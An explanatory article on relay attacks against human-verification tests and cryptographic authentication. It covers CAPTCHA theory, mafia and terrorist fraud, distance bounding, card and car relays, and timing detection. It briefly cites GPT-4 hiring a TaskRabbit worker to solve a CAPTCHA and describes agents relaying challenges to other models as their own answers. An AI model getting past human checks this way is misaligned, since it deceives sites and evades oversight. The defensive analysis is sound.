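# Relay attacks on human-verification tests by AI agents

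## What a human-verification test proves and what a relay is

A human-verification test is any check that a website or service runs to admit people and keep out software. The best-known kind is the CAPTCHA, a puzzle such as a row of warped letters or a grid of street photographs that a visitor solves before opening an account or buying a ticket. AI agents, which are language models that act through tools such as a browser, messages and payments over many steps, now encounter these tests and do not always pass. In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic published a security report with a transcript of one of its strongest models trying to pick out the shape that did not match the others in an image test. The model kept returning to the same images and reconsidering its choice until the challenge expired, according to a press account reproduced in *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?* (Schneier,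 2026). *AI agents hate CAPTCHA, too* (Capelouto, 2026) reports the same finding. A single transcript cannot show how often agents fail, but it raises the practical question of whether an agent that cannot pass a test can get past it by sending it to another solver.

In principle, an AI agent can pass a human-verification test by relaying it to a person. The verifier, the party that sets the test and decides whether the visitor passed, receives an answer but cannot directly see where it came from. What the agent gains depends on the kind of test and on what the verifier takes a pass to mean.

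### Three families of test

*Explaining CAPTCHA* (Rijo, 2026) reports that in 1997 the search engine AltaVista put a distorted-text test in front of its form for submitting web addresses. A group at Carnegie Mellon University coined the name CAPTCHA in 2000 and published a formal definition in 2003. That paper, *CAPTCHA* by von Ahn, Blum and colleagues, describes a program that generates and grades tests that most humans can pass but current computer programs cannot.

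The formal definition treats the test as a program V, the verifier, which exchanges messages with a prover and then accepts or rejects. A prover's success is the probability that V accepts, taken over the random choices on both sides. V is a CAPTCHA with parameters α, β and η if it meets two conditions. First, at least a fraction α of people must succeed with probability above β. Second, it must be possible to turn any program that succeeds with probability above η into a solution to a "hard" AI problem, one that no current program solves and that AI researchers agree is difficult. The designers may keep only the random numbers used to generate each puzzle secret.

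Nobody can prove that programs will fail a human-verification test. Von Ahn and colleagues acknowledged this, noting that on a mechanistic view the human brain is itself a program, and it passes. They still considered either outcome useful, because an unbroken CAPTCHA distinguishes people from computers and breaking one solves an AI problem.

*ACAPTCHA* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces how generative models defeated distorted text and deep learning defeated image challenges. Google's reCAPTCHA v3 and Cloudflare's Turnstile then replaced the puzzle with a behaviour score, a risk estimate that the provider computes from browser, network and interaction signals. The score belongs to the CAPTCHA family because sites use it to make the same decision, but it assumes that people and programs behave differently on a page, whether or not the program could solve a puzzle.

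A liveness check tests whether a face, voice or finger belongs to a living person who is present now, rather than coming from a recording or a synthetic image. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), the US federal standard for online login, explains the need for one by noting that bodily features are not secret. Anyone can photograph a face or lift a fingerprint from something its owner has touched. A matching face is therefore weak evidence unless the system also measures anatomy, or voluntary and involuntary reactions, that presumably only a living person in front of the sensor can supply.

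The remaining type of test is the knowledge challenge, which checks for something only the right person should know or receive, such as a password or a one-time code. It does not show whether the visitor is human, since a script can also type a password. Services use it to keep out strangers, whether human or automated.

### What a pass supports

A verifier may read as many as four claims into a passed test:

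1. A human answered (humanity).
2. That human is present in this session (presence).
3. It is a particular person, or a unique one (identity).
4. That person knows and accepts the use of the answer (consent).

A browser session is a series of exchanges between one browser and one website that the site treats as a single visit, usually by using a cookie, a small identifying file. A CAPTCHA supports only the claim that a human solved it, and only while its task stays hard for programs.

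*ThermoCAPTCHA* (Paul, Hossen and Hei, 2026) describes how a pass usually reaches the website. The page loads a script from the CAPTCHA provider, which either sends a puzzle or observes the visitor's behaviour. After a pass, the provider issues a token, a short-lived string that the website accepts as proof. The browser sends the token to the website, whose server checks it with the provider. A reCAPTCHA token expires after about two minutes. Paul and colleagues write that existing behavioural CAPTCHAs do nothing to tie the token to the device or session that earned it. They are arguing for their own competing design, which does tie it, so they are likely to state the point broadly. If they are right, a valid reCAPTCHA token shows only that some person, somewhere, satisfied the provider within about the past two minutes.

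Google caps the free version of reCAPTCHA v3 at a million assessments a month, and Rijo reports that every visitor beyond the cap gets a fixed score of 0.9. Most sites use 0.5 as the cut-off, so a pass from a site over the cap supports none of the four claims.

The first use that von Ahn and colleagues proposed for CAPTCHAs, protecting online polls, shows the difference between proving that a voter is human and proving who the voter is. In November 1999 the technology site Slashdot ran an online poll on the best graduate school in computer science. Students at Carnegie Mellon and then at MIT wrote programs that voted thousands of times. MIT finished with 21,156 votes and Carnegie Mellon with 21,032, while every other school had fewer than 1,000. Von Ahn and colleagues concluded that nobody can trust such a poll unless it admits only humans. But a poll also needs each human to vote only once,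 and a CAPTCHA cannot enforce this because one student could solve a new puzzle for each vote.

The other families of test are meant to show more in some respects. A liveness check is meant to show that a human is present, and also who that person is if the system compares the face with a stored one. But it only measures presence at the sensor, which may not be where the session is. NIST warns that a phone's front camera may capture its owner's face while the owner is doing something else, so it requires a deliberate act, such as a tap, to establish consent. A knowledge challenge is meant to establish identity. NIST also counts typing in a one-time code as a sign that the person means to log in, but this doesn't show whose login the code will complete.

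### What counts as a relay

A relay means forwarding a live challenge to a third party, the solver, and returning the solver's answer as one's own. The solver may be a person or a model. *Three-Way Dissection of a Game-CAPTCHA* (Mohamed, Sachdeva and colleagues, 2013) describes a CAPTCHA relay in which a bot sends the challenge to a human elsewhere on the internet, either a paid solver or an unsuspecting visitor to some website, and passes the response back to the server. Cryptographers have known about relays in general for longer. They distinguish mafia fraud, in which the genuine prover doesn't know about the relay, from terrorist fraud, in which the prover deliberately helps the attacker.

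Under the 2003 definition, a successful program should yield a solution to a hard AI problem, but this holds only for a program working alone. A relay succeeds by forwarding each image to a person, so converting it as the definition prescribes produces a "solution" that consists of asking a person. The site has admitted a bot and AI research has gained nothing, so neither of the two hoped-for benefits follows.

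Making the test longer doesn't help against relays either. Von Ahn and colleagues show that repetition can widen any gap between people and programs. Suppose people solve a puzzle with probability 0.9 and the best program with probability 0.1. If the site sets three puzzles and requires two correct answers, people pass 97.2% of the time and the program passes 2.8% of the time. But a program that forwards all three puzzles to a person also passes 97.2% of the time, as long as the answers come back before the time limit.

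Several other attacks also end in a false pass but need different defences. *Making Defeating CAPTCHAs Harder for Bots* (2017) sorts the ways past a CAPTCHA into software that solves the puzzle, flaws that let a bot skip it by fooling the server, and humans who solve it for the bot, knowingly or not. The first two are not relays, because software that solves the puzzle involves no third party and a skipped puzzle is never answered.

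In a replay attack, the attacker records a valid response and sends it again later. Passwords are vulnerable because the same string works every time. One-time codes resist replay, as does any protocol in which the verifier sends a fresh random value for each login. Neither defense protects against a relay, because the relayed answer is produced for the current challenge.

In a forgery, the evidence is fake. For example, an attacker can respond to a liveness check with a deepfake, a synthetic image or video of a face, either by showing it to the camera (which NIST calls a presentation attack) or by feeding it into the software that processes the camera's images (an injection attack). In a relay through a human solver, the face or answer is genuine, but it gives a false impression of who provided it and where.

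In token theft, an honest visitor passes the test in their own session, and a thief then steals the token or the cookie that keeps the session alive. Relaying can look similar. CAPTCHA farms, which pay workers to solve other people's CAPTCHAs and sell the answers, may deliver a finished token instead of a typed answer. This is still a relay because the worker produced the token for a live request.

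Open delegation differs only in that the agent does not hide. Web Bot Auth, a draft protocol, lets an agent sign its web requests so that a site can check which agent or operator sent them, and Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol adds authorisation for purchases. Xu and colleagues object that a signature identifies the holder of a credential but does not show whether that holder is a person, a script or an agent. This may matter little to a shop, because it knows whose credential it accepted and can refuse the next request, and nobody has passed off someone else's answer as their own.

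### Five hard cases

Many blind people ask a sighted person to solve CAPTCHAs for them. *Inaccessibility of CAPTCHA* (2021), a draft note from the web standards body W3C, observes that CAPTCHAs made of distorted text require blind people to do what they are least able to do. In *Are there any services that help with decrypting image Captchas?*, an early 2026 thread on the AppleVis forum, a contributor described pointing a phone at the computer screen while a volunteer from the Be My Eyes service dictated the code, all in under 30 seconds. Participants in research by the American Foundation for the Blind used unpaid sighted help for 23% of the digital barriers they met, a figure that covers all barriers, not only CAPTCHAs.

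This meets the definition of a relay. Humanity holds, and so does consent, since the volunteer can see what the code is for. Presence fails because the person who read the letters was somewhere else. Identity would also fail if the site had inferred it, because the volunteer is not the account holder. But the failure harms no one, because the person the site meant to admit was in the session throughout. Any defence that stopped every relay would lock this user out.

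An agent can hand a human-verification test back to its own user. A reporter for the technology news site Android Authority asked ChatGPT agent, OpenAI's browsing agent, to buy pizza ingredients from Walmart. Walmart's site showed a screen that required a human to press and hold a button. The agent recognised the screen and asked the reporter to take over the browser briefly. This was intended behaviour. OpenAI had already said that Operator, an earlier agent, hands control to the user when stuck, and OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT agent* describes the same pause at logins, after which the agent tries to continue from where it stopped. OpenAI has since replaced ChatGPT agent with ChatGPT Work.

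When a user presses the verification button in their own shopping session and an agent then continues, this is hardly a relay, because the challenge never left the session and the user is not a third party. All four claims are true when the user presses the button, though identity is true only by luck, since the button does not test it. A few seconds later presence is false, because the user has gone and the agent is in control. The mistake is to assume that a pass at one moment holds for the rest of the visit. If the agent had instead copied a puzzle into the chat and typed in the user's reply, the answer would have come from outside the session and presence would have been false from the start.

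**A worker answers for an unknown employer.** The CAPTCHA farm is the plainest example. The best-known case with an AI model as the employer is the 2023 test in which GPT-4 turned to a worker on the odd-job site TaskRabbit. Humanity holds, but presence and identity fail. Consent fails only partly, because workers at a farm know they are solving CAPTCHAs and have agreed to do it for pay. They are unwitting solvers in the sense that they do not know who will use the answer or for what.

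**A site visitor sees another site's puzzle.** Someone who wants to read a page solves what looks like that page's own CAPTCHA, and the answer is used to open an account on another site. Again, the answer proves only that a human solved the puzzle. The visitor has not consented to this use, because they have a false belief about which site the answer serves, whereas the farm worker merely lacks that information. Of the five cases, this is the closest to mafia fraud, because the person and the site are both honest and neither knows about the party in the middle.

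An agent that sends the image from a live challenge to a second model and returns the answer as its own is carrying out a relay, because a third party has answered. The test then fails to prove humanity, and it can't prove presence, identity or consent either, because no person was involved. This differs little from an agent solving the puzzle itself, and it looks the same to the website. Who answered still matters for working out what went wrong. If a human solver answered, the CAPTCHA worked as its designers promised, and the website inferred too much from the result. If a model answered, the 2003 premise that computers can't pass the test no longer holds, and tying the answer to the right session would not fix that.

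## Relay attacks and distance bounding in cryptography

Someone who does not know the rules of chess can play two grandmasters at once by post and either win one game or draw both, by copying each grandmaster's moves into the other game. The grandmasters are really playing each other, and neither can tell this from the moves. *Keep your enemies close* (Drimer and Murdoch, 2007) reports that the mathematician John Conway described this trick in 1976, and treats his description as the first account of a relay attack.

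### Why a flawless protocol can fail

Cryptographers met the same problem in the 1980s, soon after they had learned how to prove an identity without giving the proof away. Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir had designed a protocol for passports and bank cards. Desmedt, Goutier and Bengio, in *Special Uses and Abuses of the Fiat-Shamir Passport Protocol*, a paper from the Crypto conference of 1987, set it out in its simplest form. The issuer publishes a large number n, the product of two primes that it keeps secret. For a holder, Alice, it derives a number m from her name and personal details and gives her a square root of m modulo n, meaning a number whose square leaves the remainder m when divided by n. Finding such a root without the two primes is as hard as factoring n. Alice then proves to Bob that she has the root:

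1. Alice picks a random number s and sends Bob its square, t.
2. Bob sends back a random bit.
3. If the bit is 0, Alice sends s. If it is 1, she sends s multiplied by her secret root.
4. Bob squares what he receives and checks that the result equals t, or t times m if the bit was 1.

All arithmetic is modulo n. For example, let n = 77 and m = 23. Alice's secret can be 10, because 10² mod 77 = 23. She picks a random s = 15 and sends Bob s² mod 77, which is 71. Bob sends the bit 1, and Alice answers with 15 × 10 mod 77, which is 73. Bob squares 73 and gets 16 modulo 77, which matches 71 × 23 mod 77. An impostor can prepare for either bit but not both, so Bob has a one-half chance of catching the impostor in each round. After twenty rounds, the impostor's chance of success is less than one in a million. Bob learns nothing that would let him pose as Alice later, because the random s masks her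 secret.

The New York Times quoted Shamir as saying that he could visit "a Mafia-owned store a million successive times" and the owners would still be unable to pose as him. In reply, Desmedt and colleagues described a fraud that they named after the remark. Alice is about to pay in a restaurant owned by Bob. Meanwhile, his accomplice Carol is choosing a diamond in Dave's jewellery shop. Dave's equipment sends its challenges to Carol's card, which relays them by radio through Bob's terminal to Alice's card. Alice's answers return the same way. Dave has correctly verified Alice's identity, but she is across town, and he mistakes Carol for her.

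The attack works without breaking the mathematics. Bob and Carol never learn the secret, and they can't repeat the fraud once Alice has left. Bengio, Brassard and colleagues (1991), in *Secure Implementation of Identification Systems*, called this the middleperson attack and showed that having both sides identify themselves does not stop it, since Bob and Carol can forward those messages too. They also quoted the cryptographer Gustavus Simmons's observation that such a system identifies "the key rather than the individual." In terms of the four claims, Dave can conclude that Alice's secret took part in the exchange just now, but not that she is in his shop or has agreed to buy a diamond.

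Bengio and colleagues proposed that the verifier put the card in a closed box that blocks radio waves while the protocol runs. A dishonest restaurateur could use a fake box that leaks, but the relay would still fail because Carol's card, inside the jeweller's genuine box, could receive nothing. *Shedding Light on RFID Distance Bounding Protocols and Terrorist Fraud Attacks* (2009) lists several general techniques against relays and finds that only isolation stops distance, mafia and terrorist fraud alike. However, isolation is inconvenient at a shop counter and impractical for a car that has to recognise a key in its owner's pocket.

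### Four frauds about distance

Most later work assumes that the attackers can communicate with each other and tries to measure the distance to the genuine device. Researchers classify attacks on this measurement by who is cheating.

In distance fraud, the holder of the genuine device acts alone and pretends to be closer than they are. For example, an employee in a café across the street from her office could use a modified radio attendance badge that sends its replies before the reader's questions arrive, so the reader registers her as being at the door.

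Mafia fraud is the case of the restaurant and the jeweller, in which only the people in between are cheating.

Terrorist fraud is a relay attack in which the prover cooperates. In an example from Bengio and colleagues, Alice stays at home and answers a customs officer's challenges by radio while Carol crosses the border as Alice. The usual definition, as in *Security Analysis of two Distance-Bounding Protocols* (2011), also requires that Alice's help give Carol no advantage in future attacks, which means in particular that Alice doesn't give Carol her long-term key. Without this restriction, no protocol could prevent the fraud, because a Carol who holds Alice's key can do everything that Alice can. Desmedt and colleagues had already described that case as renting out a passport. Alice sells the use of her secret to a traveller, Brigitte, and gains a perfect alibi for any crime she commits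 while Brigitte is abroad under her name, but she risks Brigitte committing a crime as Alice.

*Low-power Distance Bounding* (2014) describes distance hijacking as an attack in which a distant attacker takes over the timed part of the protocol from an honest prover near the verifier. In the office example, the employee in the café lets a colleague's badge at the door answer the timed questions, then sends the closing message under her own name. The reader therefore attributes the colleague's distance to the employee.

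### Timing the answer

No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 0.3 metres in a nanosecond. A verifier that sends a challenge and times the reply can therefore put a ceiling on the prover's distance d:

d ≤ c · (t_round − t_processing) / 2

Here c is the speed of light, t_round is the time between sending the challenge and receiving the reply, and t_processing is the time the prover takes to respond. The division by two accounts for the signal's round trip. If a round takes 50 nanoseconds and the prover needs 10 to respond, the signal travels for 40 nanoseconds and the prover is at most 6 metres away. A relay can only lengthen the trip, so it increases the measured distance.

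Small timing errors cause large errors in the distance bound. Light travels 300 metres in a microsecond, so a one-microsecond error in the round-trip time shifts the bound by 150 metres. A cheap contactless card takes several milliseconds to do a cryptographic calculation, and an uncertainty of one millisecond in that time shifts the bound by 150 kilometres. The protocol therefore has to do all the slow cryptography outside the timed part.

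Brands and Chaum (1994), in *Distance-Bounding Protocols*, a paper they had presented in 1993, gave the first concrete way of doing this. The version for a prover that the verifier does not trust runs as follows:

1. The prover picks a random string M of n bits and sends a commitment to it, for example a cryptographic hash. The commitment hides M, but the prover cannot later pass off a different string as M.
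2. The verifier sends one random challenge bit Cᵢ and starts a clock. The prover replies at once with Rᵢ = Cᵢ ⊕ Mᵢ, which is simply Mᵢ if the challenge is 0 and the opposite bit if it is 1. The verifier stops the clock, and the two sides repeat the step n times.
3. The prover reveals M and signs the challenges and replies. The verifier checks the commitment, the replies, the signature and the times.

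The commitment is meant to prevent distance fraud. Without it, a distant prover could send any bit early and choose Mᵢ to fit once the challenge arrived. Because the commitment fixes M beforehand, a prover who replies early has to guess, and each guess has a one-half chance of being right.

The signature protects against mafia fraud. Suppose Carol stands next to the verifier while the genuine prover is too far away to answer in time. She can guess each reply, or she can send the prover a made-up challenge ahead of time and work out Mᵢ from its reply, which lets her answer the verifier correctly whatever it sends. But the prover signs the challenges it received, so if even one of Carol's differs from the verifier's, the signature is useless to her. Either way, she must guess correctly in every round, and the probability of that is (1/2)ⁿ.

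Hancke and Kuhn (2005), in *An RFID Distance Bounding Protocol*, wanted something that would run on a card with no battery and hardly any computing power. Their protocol has no commitment and no signature. The reader and the card share a secret key K. The reader sends a fresh random number, and both sides feed it with K into a pseudorandom function, whose output looks random to anyone without the key. They split the output into two strings of n bits, the registers R⁰ and R¹. In the timed rounds, the challenge bit selects a register. The card returns the next bit from that register and destroys the corresponding bit in the other one. Hancke and Kuhn give an example with eight rounds:

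| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Register R⁰ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Register R¹ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Challenge | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Reply | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Looking up one of two stored bits takes a few gate delays, so t_processing is tiny and nearly constant. The reader has both registers, so it can check every reply by itself.

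Leaving out the signature makes mafia fraud easier. Carol can again question the card early with guessed challenges. In half of the rounds her guess matches the reader's challenge, so she already has the right reply. In the other half the card has destroyed the bit she needs, so she guesses it and is right half the time. Her chance of success is 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4 in each round and (3/4)ⁿ over n rounds. A dishonest card that is too far away has the same chance on its own, because its two registers agree in about half of the rounds, and in those it can safely reply early.

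With 32 rounds, a mafia fraud has about a one in 4.3 billion chance of succeeding against Brands and Chaum's protocol and about a one in ten thousand chance against Hancke and Kuhn's. The second figure is high for a door that allows repeated attempts. Hancke and Kuhn's protocol needs 78 rounds to do better than Brands and Chaum's does with 32. Hancke and Kuhn suggest between 80 and 256 rounds, and more if the radio link is noisy. A reader that accepts some wrong bits to allow for noise also accepts some wrong guesses from an attacker. If Hancke and Kuhn's protocol allows up to two wrong bits in 32, the attacker's chance rises from one in ten thousand to about one in 150.

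The (3/4)ⁿ figure also holds only if Carol can't run the card twice on the same random number, asking for one register the first time and the other the second. Hancke and Kuhn prevent this either by keeping the card from running much faster than normal, which leaves no time for a second run, or by having the card contribute its own random number.

Even a good protocol needs a radio link that can time signals precisely. A channel's distance resolution is roughly the speed of light divided by its bandwidth. Ordinary contactless cards have a data bandwidth of about 300 kilohertz, which gives a resolution of about a kilometre. Hancke and Kuhn therefore designed their protocol for ultra-wideband radio, which sends short pulses over a wide band of frequencies. At 500 megahertz, the resolution is 60 centimetres.

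### Relays on bank cards and keyless cars

Distance bounding remained largely theoretical while the systems that needed it went into use. Drimer and Murdoch set out to show that this mattered, using Chip & PIN, the British version of the EMV standard that most card payments follow. In their scenario, a modern version of the mafia fraud, a customer puts her card into a restaurant's doctored terminal to pay a £20 bill, and at the same moment the card authorises a £2,000 purchase of a ring elsewhere. Drimer and Murdoch completed such a relayed payment in a real shop, with the consent of the merchant and the cardholder, and the BBC consumer programme *Watchdog* showed a demonstration in February 2007.

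The attackers did not face tight timing limits. When the researchers tested their equipment with a handheld reader that banks issue for online banking, transactions still went through with three extra seconds of delay between command and response. By the formula above, three seconds would allow for a card 450,000 kilometres away, farther than the Moon.

The British payments association APACS said at the time that it knew of no criminal use of the attack. Drimer and Murdoch thought thieves had easier methods, such as stealing cards or intercepting them in the post. Card fraud cost British banks £428 million in 2006 without relay attacks. Drimer and Murdoch then built a prototype of a distance-bounding terminal and card, adapting Hancke and Kuhn's protocol to run over a chip card's wired contacts. As far as they knew, it was the first complete implementation of a secure distance-bounding protocol.

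They also saw that the people best placed to notice a fraud may not care, a problem that a protocol does not solve. A merchant who examined the card closely might have caught their relay, but a merchant selling software loses almost nothing if a sale is fraudulent. The timing check does not depend on the sales assistant's attention, because the terminal carries it out.

Keyless cars have the same weakness. A keyless car unlocks when its key is nearby and starts when the key is inside. In *Relay Attacks on Passive Keyless Entry and Start Systems in Modern Cars*, Francillon, Danev and Capkun (2011) tested ten systems from eight manufacturers, nine of them car models and one an aftermarket kit. They could open and start the car in every case, with the key up to 50 metres away and out of sight. Strong encryption between car and key did not prevent the attack, because the relay forwarded the signal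 without decrypting it. Francillon and colleagues attributed the flaw to the assumption that a key able to communicate with the car must be near it, which is false when someone extends the range.

Their wireless relay added little delay beyond the signal's flight time, so a generous time limit would not have caught it. The immediate measures they could offer owners all disabled the keyless function. For a lasting fix, they proposed a new system with distance bounding.

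### What protects cards and cars now

Mastercard added a relay resistance protocol to its contactless specification in 2016. The terminal sends the card a random number and times the reply. If the time falls outside the range the card declares, the terminal tries again, and after three failures it rejects the payment. This is a basic form of distance bounding, but it times a whole message at the application level rather than single bits at the radio level. Hancke and Kuhn warned against application-level timing in 2005, because the layers underneath make the arrival time imprecise.

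In *Practical EMV relay protection*, Radu, Chothia and colleagues (2022) tested a card with this protection and found that its response time varied noticeably with its distance from the reader. A relayed response from a well-placed card could therefore take as long as a direct response from an honest customer's badly placed card. Fixing the card in one place would solve this, but they considered it unusable in practice. Visa had proposed a different countermeasure, which ties low-level radio data from the card into the payment message and doesn't require the reader to time anything. Radu and colleagues defeated it with ordinary smartphones, one of them modified, and Visa replied that its proposal was meant to stop unmodified phones.

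Phone payments have another defence against relays. They usually need a fingerprint, a face or a PIN to confirm the owner's consent, so a locked phone in the victim's pocket will not pay. Apple relaxed this rule in 2019 so that passengers could pass ticket barriers without unlocking their phones. Radu and colleagues found that this exception let them relay a payment from a locked iPhone with a Visa card to an ordinary shop reader, and they tested amounts up to £1,000. Apple and Visa each thought the other should fix the problem, and neither had done so when the paper appeared.

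Radu and colleagues' own proposal, L1RP, keeps Mastercard's timed exchange but moves it to the radio protocol, where they measured short and stable response times. It also includes the result of the exchange in the data that the card authenticates. The researchers proved its security with Tamarin, a program that checks protocols for flaws. According to *ISO-based Relay-Protected Contactless Payments*, the project's web page, Mastercard and EMVCo, the body that maintains the payment standard, have accepted the design, and work to integrate it into the radio standard for contactless cards is under way.

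It is less clear how much of this has reached shops. Hofmeier, Basin and colleagues (2025) wrote in *SoK*, a review of attacks on contactless payments, that Mastercard's protection seemed to be available in neither cards nor terminals, but they relied on the 2022 paper for this rather than on newer observations. EMVCo has since published a single specification to replace the separate variants of the contactless protocol that each card network maintains, and The Paypers' *EMVCo publishes specification for contactless and mobile payments* lists the mitigation of relay attacks among its features. According to a reseller's announcement, Flexipos' *PAX Technology earns EMVCo C8 certification for its A920Pro terminal*, a terminal from the manufacturer PAX is certified for the specification, including relay resistance. This is weak evidence of what happens at a till, because the card must support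 the protection too. EMVCo was also still revising the older version in 2026, when its list of technical updates included an alternative way to time Mastercard's exchange.

All of these schemes trust the reader to measure the time. Boureanu, Chothia and colleagues, in *Security Analysis and Implementation of Relay-Resistant Contactless Payments*, point out that a rogue reader therefore trivially breaks them. A bank cannot verify the distance measurement in a payment message, because the measurement comes from the terminal. They propose basing the measurement on tamper-resistant hardware inside the reader.

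For cars the replacement is ultra-wideband radio, whose current standard, IEEE 802.15.4z, includes ranging packets meant to be unforgeable. *UWBAD* (2024) reports that Ghost Peak, an attack on the distance measurement itself that makes a device seem closer than it is, works against systems that follow this standard. *Resilient Random Time-hopping Reply against Distance Attacks in UWB Ranging* (2024) cites this attack and another study on how device clocks undermine secure ranging. Clocks would matter because the formula includes t_processing. If a device takes 300 microseconds to prepare its reply and its clock is off by ten parts in a million, the error in t_processing is 3 nanoseconds, or about 45 centimetres. An error of that size is harmless, but a device that accepts a false correction to its clock may accept a much larger one.

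*UWBAD* presents a jamming attack that stops the car from getting new distance measurements without changing the measured distance. In one scenario, the owner walks away and the car still treats the key as being beside it. A policy of treating a missing measurement as a failed one would defend against this, because the car would then lock.

### Making help expensive

The defenses described so far protect a cardholder or car owner who does not want the relay to happen, but a prover who cooperates with the attacker can defeat both classic protocols. Under Hancke and Kuhn's, Alice computes the two registers for one session and sends them to Carol, who stands next to the reader and answers every challenge instantly. Boureanu (2013), in *Towards Secure Distance Bounding*, gives this as the reason the protocol fails against terrorist fraud. Alice lends her identity for only one use, because Carol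 can't recover the key from the registers, which come from a one-way function, and can't reuse them once the reader sends a new random number. Brands and Chaum's protocol has the same weakness, since Alice can give Carol the string M and sign the closing message from home.

A protocol resists terrorist fraud if Alice cannot help Carol without giving away her long-term key. One way to achieve this is to set the second register to R¹ = R⁰ ⊕ K, where K is the key and ⊕ is bitwise XOR. In each round the card sends a bit from only one register, which by itself reveals nothing about K. But Carol doesn't know which register the reader will query, so she needs both, and from both she can compute the key. If the registers in the table above came from such a protocol, the key would be 11101101, with a 1 wherever the first two rows differ.

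Alice can't give Carol a realistic chance of passing without revealing enough of the key for Carol to work out the rest. If Alice gives her only one of the two bits in five of the rounds, Carol still passes about 24% of the time, but she is missing only five bits of the key and has just 32 candidates to try. To keep 80 bits secret, Alice would have to withhold a bit in each of 80 rounds, which cuts Carol's chance of passing to about one in ten billion.

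Because the replies depend on the key, an attacker in the middle who alters single bits and watches whether the reader still accepts may learn the key piece by piece. The designer therefore has to make sure that failed runs leak nothing.

Whether the threat deters someone depends on what else their key gives them access to. A person who would lose access to their bank account has a reason to refuse, but someone whose key opens only one door or a day-old account loses little by giving it away. The passport rental that Desmedt and colleagues described shows that a person may give up even a valuable credential for money. Bengio and colleagues wanted to keep the secret from its owner by storing it inside a tamper-proof card. The owner then cannot compute registers for a friend but can still hand over the card, and distance bounding does not detect this because the card is at the counter.

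### What the protocols take for granted

Distance bounding rests on three premises, and the failures above mostly come from giving up one of them.

The prover must hold a secret, because the verifier can't learn where the prover is by timing a reply that someone else could have sent. In Echo, a system Hancke and Kuhn mention, the prover sends back the random number it received, so an accomplice close to the verifier can reply just as well.

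The secret must sit in a trusted device that responds almost instantly, in a time the verifier knows to within nanoseconds. The device must also destroy the bit it did not use and answer only once. A person takes seconds to read a picture and type a reply, and that time varies by seconds, so a timing check on human answers needs a justification other than the speed of light.

The verifier and prover must share a physical channel on which nothing can overtake the signal. Echo sent its replies by ultrasound. Sound is slow, which makes it easy to time but also lets an attacker carry the message most of the way by radio and arrive early. The verifier must also time the physical signal, because once a message has passed through buffers, error correction and retransmission, its arrival time is a poor measure of distance.

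A CAPTCHA on a website meets none of these conditions. It is meant to admit any person, so the visitor holds no secret that a paid solver would lack. The answer comes from a person or program unknown to the site, and it arrives over the internet, where a delay of ten milliseconds is normal and would correspond to 1,500 kilometres in the formula. Logging in with a passkey on a phone that uses Bluetooth to check that the computer is nearby does involve a secret and a known device, but it recognises an account holder rather than a human being.

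## Whether response times can reveal a relayed answer

A website can't measure how far away a visitor is, but it might detect a relayed answer by its delay, because the challenge has to travel to a solver and back. This works only if the detour takes long enough to notice, the site's operator knows how long an honest answer takes, and honest visitors aren't slow for other reasons. All three conditions are hard to meet when the answer comes from a person.

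### Travel time and solving time

The farthest point on Earth is about 20,000 kilometres away along the surface. Light would take about 133 milliseconds to get there and back, or about 200 milliseconds in optical fibre, where it travels about a third slower. Real cables don't follow the shortest path and network equipment adds delay, but the round trip to even a very distant solver adds only a fraction of a second to a relayed answer.

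The time people take to solve a puzzle varies by much more than that. In *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs*, Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues (2023) had 1,400 online workers solve 14,000 CAPTCHAs of the kinds popular websites use, and timed each one from when the puzzle appeared to when the participant submitted an answer. The table gives the lowest and highest average time for each type, across difficulty levels and versions of the study. The last column converts the difference into distance using the distance-bounding formula, in which one second corresponds to 150,000 kilometres.

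| Type of CAPTCHA | Average solve time (seconds) | Gap as a distance (km) |
|---|---|---|
| reCAPTCHA, click only | 3.1–4.9 | 270,000 |
| Distorted text | 9–15.3 | 945,000 |
| reCAPTCHA, images | 15–26 | 1,650,000 |
| hCaptcha, images | 18–32 | 2,100,000 |
| Slider puzzle | 28–30 | 300,000 |
| Game, such as rotating an object | 18–42 | 3,600,000 |

Any two points on the Earth's surface are within about 20,000 kilometres of each other, so a bound of 270,000 kilometres does not exclude anyone on Earth. These gaps are also between averages, and individuals differ more.

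The site cannot easily narrow the range by learning what is normal for its own visitors. In the study, half of the main group knew they were there to solve CAPTCHAs. The other half believed they were testing account-creation forms, and they took 26.7% longer on average. For the easy click-only test, the difference was 1.8 seconds, or 57.5%. Solve times also rose with age by an average of 0.09 seconds per year, or 4.5 seconds between ages 20 and 70.

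Even one person's response times change over repeated attempts. *Dazed & Confused* (2023), a study of reCAPTCHA v2 with real users, reports that a person's first attempt at the checkbox was 35% slower than the tenth. If the tenth takes three seconds, the first takes about four, and the difference is about five times as long as a signal takes to reach the far side of the world and return.

If honest answers to a puzzle follow a bell curve with a mean of 20 seconds and a standard deviation of 5, a site willing to turn away the slowest 5% of honest visitors would set its limit at 28.2 seconds. Relaying the puzzle to an equally quick solver on the other side of the world would add 0.2 seconds, which raises the share of answers over the limit from 5% to 5.4%. Real data would be harder to work with, because Searles and colleagues found skewed solve times for every type of CAPTCHA and heavy tails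 for all but one.

In principle, a site could average a visitor's response times over many puzzles. The random error of the average shrinks with the square root of the number of puzzles, so 2,500 puzzles would reduce it to 0.1 seconds, and a delay of 0.2 seconds would begin to be detectable. At 20 seconds each, those puzzles would take almost 14 hours, and visitors would quit long before then. When Searles and colleagues paid 574 people to solve ten CAPTCHAs, 174 gave up before the end. The site would also need to know each visitor's true average to within about a tenth of a second.

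Some relays add a longer delay because someone has to pick up the job before solving it, and a longer delay is easier to detect. If that takes ten seconds in the example above, the limit of 28.2 seconds catches about 64% of relayed answers instead of 5.4%. This delay depends on the solver's availability and has little to do with distance. A well-staffed service keeps the wait short, and a worker who solves puzzles all day may make up part of it by solving faster than an ordinary visitor. If the solver is a model, there may be no queue.

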